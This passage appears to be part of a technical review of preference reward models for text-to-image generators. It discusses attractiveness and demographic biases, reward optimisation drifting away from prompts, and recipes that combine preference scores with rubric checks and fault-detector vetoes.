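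The poster adds prompts for socially critical pictures, such as ones about war, pollution or censorship. It reports that DanceFlux consistently made more polished and less critical pictures than FLUX Krea, and that HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux picture higher in all 20 pairs. These scores are weak evidence of a bias against criticism, because DanceFlux was trained to make pictures that preference models score highly, whatever the subject.

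### Paintings and photographs

Guo and colleagues also scored existing art with reward models. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while pictures Nano Banana generated from ordinary captions average 12.1. About 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset of artworks with human ratings, scored well below generated pictures, and some reward models ranked them below even the output of very early generators such as DALL-E mini.

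These scores are hard to interpret. Because of the prompt offsets, a score for *The Scream* under one caption is not comparable with the average for other pictures under other captions. The low scores may also reflect how few paintings the reward models were trained on. Guo and colleagues argue that low scores will discourage generators from producing such styles whatever the cause, but that doesn't follow for group-relative training. If every expressionist picture in a group scores 8 points too low, the error cancels. Training discourages the style only if the reward model gives higher scores to the less expressionist pictures within a group, and the scores for paintings don't show whether it does.

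The poster extends the test to 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur or dreamlike effects. It shows ImageReward scores between −6.37 and −8.64 for four of them. These scores are at least 11 standard deviations below ImageReward's average for ordinary Nano Banana pictures, so the scores may come from a different reward model.

### The argument from autonomy

Guo and colleagues use these results in a moral argument, which can be put in five premises:

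1. Average preference is a statistic, and no actual user is the average person.
2. People have good reasons to ask for pictures that most people dislike, such as satire, anti-war art or a portrait of grief.
3. An image generator is a tool for carrying out its user's ideas, like a photo editor.
4. Such a tool may follow common taste where a request leaves something open, but it should follow an explicit request even if most people would dislike the result.
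5. Reward models of general preference, and generators trained on them, often override explicit requests.

They conclude that training on one universal taste takes away a decision that belongs to the user.

Common taste is a reasonable default for whatever the user left open, because the model has to choose something, and a choice that pleases most people is better than one that doesn't. The disagreement is only about explicit requests, where it is hard to see why the majority's taste should count at all, since the majority won't be using the picture.

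A stronger objection is that some of the requested qualities are technical defects. A VLM wrote the test prompts from descriptions of bad ratings, and one prompt asks for objects that look broken and are impossible to make out. Few users write prompts like that, so HPSv3's 38% is weak evidence of how often real requests go wrong. Blur and noise are also easy to add afterwards with ordinary software, while turning a happy face into a grieving one is much harder. The results on emotions therefore support the argument better than those on noise.

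Guo and colleagues distinguish harmful pictures from those that are merely ugly or sad, and their definition excludes unsafe content. This is their answer to developers who might defend preference training as protection from disturbing material. They also argue that a minority of users should not get worse results for the majority's convenience, even if most users benefit from polished pictures. Nano Banana is a better answer to that second objection, because it shows that at least a large commercial system can serve both groups.

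The paper makes the stronger claim that developers remove the user's ability to dissent. That is an exaggeration as long as users can switch to a generator that does what they ask, but it would become more accurate if most developers trained on similar preferences. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of 18 open-weight generators on a public leaderboard. Ten had some form of preference training, three had none, and the documentation was inconclusive for the other five.

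Guo and colleagues also predict that people will adapt to the models. Users would learn to expect glossy pictures, and training on their later votes would make the next generator's pictures even glossier. This "reversed alignment" is plausible, but they did not test whether users' tastes change.

### Attractive faces look like better pictures

This problem can arise even with ordinary requests. Mannering and colleagues studied whether people mistake an attractive face for a good picture of a face. They recruited 51 participants and kept 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by aesthetic preference, and then rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. They told participants that all the pictures were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities.

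Each set contained two real photographs, so the researchers could compare their rankings without interference from a generator's faults. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, whether they were judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006) or fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Faces that seemed trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker.

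The fidelity condition matters most, because choosing the more attractive face is a reasonable answer to a question about aesthetic preference but a mistake when the question is about fidelity. Even in that condition, differences between the photographs, such as lighting or make-up, may have affected judgments of both fidelity and attractiveness. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating. The small p-values indicate that the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size.

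Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings from the participants' rankings to estimate how this could affect a leaderboard. When they matched less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1 out of 100) against more attractive generated ones (average 67.9), the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, by a smaller margin of 9.8 rating points, they led by only 12 Elo points.

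The simulation shows that votes on faces could reward attractiveness over realism, but not how much this affects current leaderboard rankings. The researchers selected the pairs by attractiveness, and every picture was a face. On a real voting site, many prompts do not involve people, and a generator would gain only if its faces were consistently more attractive than its rivals'.

### From raters to reward models

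Mannering and colleagues next tested whether reward models have the same bias. They took 100 photographs of faces and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as pale skin, a pointed nose or attractiveness, which produced 16,000 pictures. They correlated the strength of each edit with the reward models' scores.

For four of the five preference models, the "attractive" edit correlated more strongly with the score than any other of the 40 attributes: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30, and was not among the top five for CLIP or for an aesthetic predictor without preference training. HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS also gave lower scores to chubbier faces, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.58.

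An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make the picture smoother or cleaner, so the researchers checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two datasets with attractiveness labels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores, which is modest for a single picture, but it was still by far the best predictor in a regression on all the labelled attributes.

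ImageReward's smaller bias fits the user study, because its annotators' instructions focused on fidelity and alignment more than personal taste. When detailed captions replaced a generic one, ImageReward's bias disappeared, while the other four models' biases generally shrank but remained. ImageReward also differs from those models in other ways, including its base model, so the instructions are only one possible explanation.

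### What optimisation does to faces

Even a modest bias in a reward model can have a large effect once a generator is trained to maximise the model's score. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and a small face generator with PickScore. In both cases, predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more feminine.

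In another test, ReNO optimised the starting noise of pictures for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A network trained on human ratings scored the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. PixArt-α followed the prompt well before optimisation, with an average of 0.15, but the average rose to 0.87 after 20 steps of optimising for HPSv2.1. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 received the prompt throughout, yet its score rose as the pictures moved away from the request.

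Besides taste, the reward model's weak text understanding may also be a cause. HPSv2.1 is built on CLIP, and the original HPSv2 was close to chance at choosing captions on Winoground. If HPSv2.1 barely distinguishes "unattractive" from "attractive", it would push the face in the wrong direction even with perfect preference labels. In a smaller test with 50 steps, attractiveness rose whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or just a face.

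Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found similar effects with the same method. They chose starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor, and then optimised the score. With HPS as the reward, their classifier labelled as White 89% of the people it had not labelled White before optimisation, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for plain CLIP. Optimising PickScore raised the share of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

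The direction of the change depends on the reward model and the prompt. Mannering and colleagues found that faces became more feminine, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men when prompts named occupations. Their classifier was based on CLIP, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. If a user left race and gender open, these changes don't override an explicit request, but someone who wants to improve a picture they already like would not expect it to show a different person.

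Narrow beauty standards can also come from a model's original training data, not just preference training. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 pictures of people with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, and had people rate 1,200 of them. Lighter skin appeared in 86.5% of the pictures, and raters placed 74% in a younger age group. Prompts with traits often considered ugly, such as a wide nose, produced more sexualised pictures. Mannering and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large among the generators without preference training, so at least some of this bias probably comes from the original training data.

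The Qwen team (Xu and colleagues) considered general aesthetic scores insufficient for pictures of people, so they trained their portrait reward on ratings of facial attractiveness and realistic skin and hair. That may suit most portrait requests, but it also favours attractive faces when the prompt asks for a plain or unattractive one.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Their correction takes the original score $S$ and the predicted attractiveness $A$, and computes

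$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{I}(A;\hat S)$$

The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. If attractive faces score too high, $\beta_0$ is negative and lowers their scores.

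The team fitted the constants on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all the reward models and generators, the correlations initially ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, and afterwards from −0.01 to 0.11.

This shows that a very simple correction can remove most of the dependence, but not that the corrected scores are better. Distorted faces are usually less attractive, so the correction may also remove some of the penalty for real faults. To test this, researchers would need people's judgments of fidelity for faces of similar attractiveness. The correction also doesn't use the prompt, so when a user asks for an unattractive face, it can stop the score from favouring an attractive one, but it doesn't raise the score of an image that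 follows the request.

### Faults that a perfect predictor would share

A reward model that predicted every label correctly would still reproduce the labels' faults. One way to find these faults would be to show Guo and colleagues' picture pairs to annotators following each dataset's original instructions. If the annotators chose the ordinary picture, the labels would be at fault, and a more accurate reward model would not help.

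HPSv2's instructions put attractiveness before the match with the prompt, so when a prompt asks for blur, annotators who follow them will almost always choose the more attractive picture over the blurred one. PickScore learned from people who wrote their own prompts and had no such rule. It chose the requested picture in 85% of pairs, compared with 57% for HPSv2.1, although both started from CLIP. This difference is what we would expect if the labels matter, but two reward models are too few to prove the cause. HPSv3's strict filtering for agreement between annotators probably adds to the problem.

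The preference for attractive faces also comes at least partly from the labels, because people favoured such faces in their rankings even when asked about fidelity. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) provides experimental evidence that labels can have this effect. It trained two reward models on the same CLIP image encoder, one with labels that favoured pictures of men and one with labels that favoured pictures of women. Each reward model then shifted a video generator towards the gender its labels favoured.

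HPSv3's choice of a happy face when the prompt asks for an angry one looks more like a prediction error. Nothing in the annotators' instructions favours smiles, and most people who read "an angry face" would presumably choose the angry one. HPSv3 may have learned from other pairs that cheerful pictures tend to win. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would probably not make this mistake, so better training could fix it. The drift towards White faces comes only partly from preference training, since a weaker drift also appears with a CLIP model that had none.

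Even with better instructions, annotators' labels would still reflect their own taste. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* gives the example of a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s, which would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. More votes would only measure that taste more precisely. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a reward model trained on about 5 million votes but still adds separate scores for whether a picture contains what the user asked for.

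## Combining learned preference with explicit checks of the request

Developers can keep a score for general preference and add separate checks that the output follows the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives a full recipe for doing this and tests it in live voting. The researchers work at Arena Intelligence, which runs Arena, a public voting site separate from GenAI Arena.

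### Five million votes as the only target

The Arena team trained a reward model on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. The model adds a scoring head to Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, and is much larger than HPSv3. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The team also slightly shifted the colours of the training pictures and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on such details.

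They then made this score the only reward for FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, and trained it with DiffusionNFT. The score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, even the best checkpoint won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator across 1,000 prompts. The trained generator lost more than half of the comparisons on faithfulness to the prompt, and more as training went on, but it stayed at least level with the original on aesthetics. When PickScore was the reward, the trained generator did worse than the original from the first checkpoint.

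### Questions about what the prompt asks for

The first addition comes from Arena-T2I-Hard, an earlier 2026 benchmark and training recipe by some of the same researchers. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average. Some questions depend on others. If the prompt is for a colouring page with tiny skulls, one question is whether there are skulls and another is whether they are tiny. If there are no skulls, the second counts as "no" without being asked. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions, and the faithfulness reward is the share of "yes" answers.

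The faithfulness reward works badly on its own. A generator trained with it alone won only 36.6% of comparisons with the original generator, because its pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery. Arena-T2I-Hard adds the faithfulness reward to a preference score, which raised the win rate to 58.9%.

The combination still encourages the generator to overdo what the prompt asks for. One prompt asks for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained with Arena-T2I-Hard also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A solid toy is easier to recognise than one made of steam, so it probably makes a "yes" from the check more likely, even though it contradicts the prompt.

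### Penalising additions only for strict prompts

The second addition is a set of questions about things that should not be in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro first classifies each prompt as strict, neutral or open, depending on how much freedom it leaves. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. For strict prompts, about 31% of the total, the model then writes questions about explicit exclusions, the background and the style, plus a general one about prominent objects that the prompt did not request. The constraint reward is again the share of "yes" answers, and it applies only to these prompts.

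The team calls this restriction intent gating. With PickScore as the preference score, applying the constraints to every prompt lowered the win rate from 57.7% to 52.0%, while applying them only to strict prompts gave 58.1%. A user who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy with some flowers beside it, but constraints applied to every prompt would penalise the flowers.

The classification is only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini on 77.8% of them across the three classes. For training, the distinction that matters is whether a prompt is strict, and on that they agreed 89.5% of the time, though labelling every prompt non-strict would already give 69.5%. Gemini missed 22 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict, and the researchers disagreed with 20 of the 120 that it labelled strict. Because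 the researchers did not write the prompts, the audit measures how well two readings of a prompt agree, not whether either matches what the user wanted.

When a neutral prompt contains an explicit exclusion, Gemini writes a constraint question for it, but the gate leaves that question out of the reward. Only the faithfulness questions can then enforce the exclusion.

### Cancelling a reward without paying for compliance

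After training with these three rewards, the team examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the user wanted another style, such as a storybook illustration. The team built a detector for each fault. The text detector examines one picture. The photo detector applies only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style, and it compares the picture with one from the original generator, in both orders.

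Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the training reward, so a picture without artefacts earned a higher total. The Arena team uses its detectors as a veto instead. Let $z_{\text{pref}}$ be the preference score after subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Let $v$ be 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault, and 0 otherwise. The preference reward becomes

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0)$$

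and the total is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. Suppose a picture for a strict prompt has a preference score of 1.5, a faithfulness score of 0.4 and a constraint score of 0.2. Its total is 2.1. If it contains garbled text, the veto cancels the 1.5 and leaves 0.6. If the preference score had been −0.8, the veto would change nothing, and the total would be −0.2 with or without the garbled text.

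If the detectors rewarded compliance, a dull picture could earn a reward just for containing no text. This version did much worse than the veto in tests. With the Arena reward model, it won 52.6% of comparisons, compared with 63.5% for the veto. With PickScore, it won 41.9%, compared with 57.1%.

The veto still trains the generator to avoid faults that the detectors flag, because training compares pictures made from the same prompt. If two pictures both have a preference score of 1.5 and one is vetoed, the other ends up 1.5 points ahead. If both have a score of −0.5, a veto makes no difference. Avoiding a fault therefore raises the reward only for pictures with an above-average preference score, where a detected fault is most likely to be an exploit.

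The recipe's definition of "above average" has a weakness. The team describes averaging over the whole batch, which contains 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so some prompts may have nearly all their scores below the batch average. The veto would then rarely act on those prompts, however much garbled text their pictures contained. Averaging within each prompt would avoid this.

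### Results with VLM judges

The last step averages the weights of two trained generators, one trained without the detectors and one with them. The table gives the share of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev that each version won, according to two judges:

| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
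| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| With constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| With detectors as well | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

Adding the faithfulness questions to a preference score helps in every column. The evidence for the constraints is less consistent. With Gemini as the judge, they add 5.3 points with the Arena reward model and almost nothing with PickScore, while with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the pattern is reversed. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The detectors raise the win rate in only one column, by 0.6 points, but they probably do reduce garbled text, since clean text accounts for 9% of wins with them and 3% without.

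These win rates are somewhat too high because Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the best of five checkpoints for each version on the same 1,000 prompts that the table reports. The team also trained each version only once, so gaps of a few points could change with another random seed. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which were not used to choose checkpoints, the full recipe had a win rate of 60.1%, compared with 55.6% for preference and faithfulness only and 52.7% for preference alone.

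### More votes, and a live test

To measure the value of more votes, the team repeated the training with earlier snapshots of the Arena reward model, using the three rewards without the detectors. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 preference pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Most of the gain came between 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, while the elevenfold increase from 500,000 to the full set added about three points. The early gain may not be due to the number of votes alone, because all the snapshots come from one training run with about 1,000 pairs per update, and the first had received only about ten updates.

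Live voting is better evidence than any of these win rates because people chose between pictures without knowing which generator made them. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1133 to 1190 with the first version of the recipe and to 1202 with the full version. The total gain of 69 points corresponds to the full version winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. Given the margins of error, the true gain is probably between 50 and 90 points.

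The team also trained Ideogram 4, already the best open generator on the site. They left out the detectors but added a reward for correctly rendered text, because training had damaged the model's ability to render it. Its rating rose from 1204 to 1224, above every other open model on the leaderboard in early September 2026. Preference training alone had made this generator much worse, with a win rate of 26.6% with Gemini as the judge.

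The reward model learned from votes on the same site as the live test, which favours the recipe because the generator was trained to suit the audience that later judged it. A different audience might prefer the new version by a smaller margin.

### Reward models that write down their reasons

Three other projects from 2026 build explicit reasons into the reward model itself. RationalRewards, from Wang and colleagues, writes a critique of each picture and then scores it on faithfulness to the text, physical and visual quality, and rendered text. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives an unmodified VLM a written list of criteria before it compares two pictures. RubricRM, from Kan and colleagues, writes new criteria for each prompt, gives each criterion $i$ a weight $w_i$, and scores both pictures from 0 to 4:

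$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i\,s_i(x)$$

All three projects use a VLM to give reasons for choices people have already made. Wang and colleagues tell a 32-billion-parameter model which picture people preferred and ask it to justify that choice. They then give the same model only the justification, and keep the justification if the model can identify the preferred picture from it. About 72% pass. An eight-billion-parameter model then learns to write similar justifications without being told which picture people preferred.

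That check shows that the reasons lead to the right choice, but not that they are true or that the annotators chose for those reasons. If the teacher describes a distorted hand that isn't in the rejected picture, the justification still passes because it points to the right answer.

Learning to give reasons seems to improve accuracy. Kan and colleagues trained the same nine-billion-parameter network on the same preference pairs, and it reached 66.4% on MMRB2 with labels alone and 70.3% with the written criteria and scores. Reinforcement learning on the separate scores raised this to 72.0%. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit. Their model scored 57.4% when trained to copy the judgments of a teacher that had not seen the human choices, compared with 64.2% for RationalRewards.

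| Reward model | What it writes | MMRB2, same VLM unaided | MMRB2 | FLUX.1-dev after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RationalRewards, 8B | A critique of each picture | 59.4% | 64.2% | 70.3 |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | One list of criteria per task | 75.1% | 78.9% | 65.9 |
| RubricRM, 9B | Weighted criteria for each prompt | 66.9% | 72.0% | Not tested |

The last column gives scores on UniGenBench++, an updated version of UniGenBench, where FLUX.1-dev starts at 61.0. The two generators had different training methods and prompts, so their scores do not show which reward model is better for training generators.

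Comparisons within each project are more informative. Using the unmodified 32-billion-parameter VLM as the reward raised FLUX.1-dev's score to 66.5, and RationalRewards, at a quarter of the size, raised it almost four points higher. Training on a mix of older scores, including PickScore and HPSv2, left it at 60.1, slightly below where it started. Training on RationalRewards also improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by almost ten points overall, but lowered its text-rendering score from 15.2 to 10.1.

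In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, most of the gain on FLUX.1-dev came from the judge rather than the criteria. Training with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge raised GenEval accuracy from 66% to 77% without the criteria and to 80% with them. For BAGEL, another open generator, the criteria contributed half of a ten-point gain.

### Whether the criteria follow the prompt

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes its criteria as specific to each prompt, but it combines them into a single list and reuses that list for every prompt in a task. The published list for image generation has ten themes, including architecture, lighting, texture, anatomy, colour and traces of AI generation, but none covers whether the image shows what the user requested. The judge also receives the prompt, which probably explains why GenEval accuracy still improved. But the list includes criteria penalising surreal elements and favouring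 natural lighting, which could work against a user who asks for a neon-lit dream scene.

Written criteria also did little to make the judge consistent. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 84.5% of human choices in the HPDv3 test set with the pictures in their original order, but only 49.9% with the order swapped. The automatic criteria narrowed this gap from 34.6 to 31.6 points. Adding a few examples of human choices, with reasons, narrowed it to 10.3 points.

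RubricRM can adapt to an unusual request. For the blurry party photo, suppose it gives a weight of 0.4 to the requested blur, 0.3 to the party scene and 0.3 to visual quality. If the blurred picture scores 4, 4 and 1 on these criteria and the sharp picture scores 0, 4 and 4, the blurred picture wins by 3.1 to 2.4. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sharp picture wins by 3.2 to 2.5. The result depends on the weight RubricRM gives to the blur, which the prompt doesn't specify.

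Other models would write somewhat different criteria. Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write criteria for the same 400 comparisons, and gave them the human choice for each. On average, two models' lists overlapped by only 53%. Several lists can be reasonable for one prompt, but a user would probably not consider them interchangeable.

RubricRM also receives the two pictures before it writes the criteria, and it learned from a teacher that was given the result of the comparison. It may therefore write criteria that suit the picture it already favours. RewardVerse avoids this by writing its criteria before it receives the clip.

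### Revising the prompt without retraining

A written critique can also improve a picture without changing the generator. In the method of Wang and colleagues, RationalRewards scores each quality of the generated picture from 1 to 4. If any score is below 3, it writes a more specific prompt that addresses the fault, and the generator makes one more picture from that prompt. The critique takes about 0.4 seconds per picture.

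The published results are for image editing, where the prompt says how to change an existing picture. On ImgEdit-Bench, the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext scored 3.52 originally, 3.84 after retraining with reinforcement learning, and 4.01 with prompt revision. Wang and colleagues present prompt revision as a method that can beat retraining. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say the 4.01 came from adding prompt revision to the retrained model. If that is right, the comparison shows only that the two methods work well together.

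The evidence is clearer for examining the picture before revising the instruction. On PICA-Bench, a test of physically realistic edits, rewriting the instruction before making any picture raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 45.3, and revising it after a critique of the first picture raised the score to 48.1. Part of the difference between the two methods may come from the second attempt. A fairer comparison would let the method that rewrites in advance make two pictures and keep the better one.

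Revising the prompt could also remove something the user wanted. The scoring guide for visual quality lists blurring and noise as faults. If the user asked for a blurry party photo, the picture could therefore score below 3 and lead to a new prompt for a sharper one. The revised prompt is in plain words, though, so an application could show it to the user before making the second picture.

### Intent, or several substitutes for it

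Explicit questions can reward a picture for something that most people dislike, which an average-preference score can hardly do. If the user asks for a blurry photo, the question "Is the photo blurry?" favours the blurred picture whatever the voters' taste. But the Arena recipe asks about 18 questions, so failing this one lowers the faithfulness reward by only 0.056. If that reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the batch, the loss is 0.56 after normalisation. A sharp picture with a preference score more than 0.56 higher would then still score higher overall, unless the constraint questions also penalised it.

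VLMs make almost all the judgements about what the request means and whether a picture meets it. In the Arena recipe, Gemini models write the questions and judge how strict each prompt is. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions and is also the base of the preference model, so if it fails to detect a sixth finger on a hand, the preference score and the checks may both miss the fault. CrossPairs take their correct answers from existing datasets, but the Arena team acknowledges that no person has checked the 182,000 faithfulness questions. The detectors cover only the two faults the team had already found, so a new exploit would go unnoticed until someone examined the pictures again.

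The recipe is also least informative about short prompts, which leave most of the user's intent unstated. The team removed many vague one-line prompts before training, along with non-English ones. In the tests with VLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash expanded each remaining prompt before the generator received it, so it supplied many of the details the user had left open.

The recipe therefore replaces one substitute for intent with several, which is still an improvement because the substitutes fail in different ways and voters preferred the result. Researchers could test more directly whether it captures intent by asking people to write a prompt, mark how much freedom it leaves, and correct the list of automatic questions before seeing any pictures. They could then measure how often the automatic questions miss something the user cares about, and whether training on the corrected questions produces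 pictures those users prefer.
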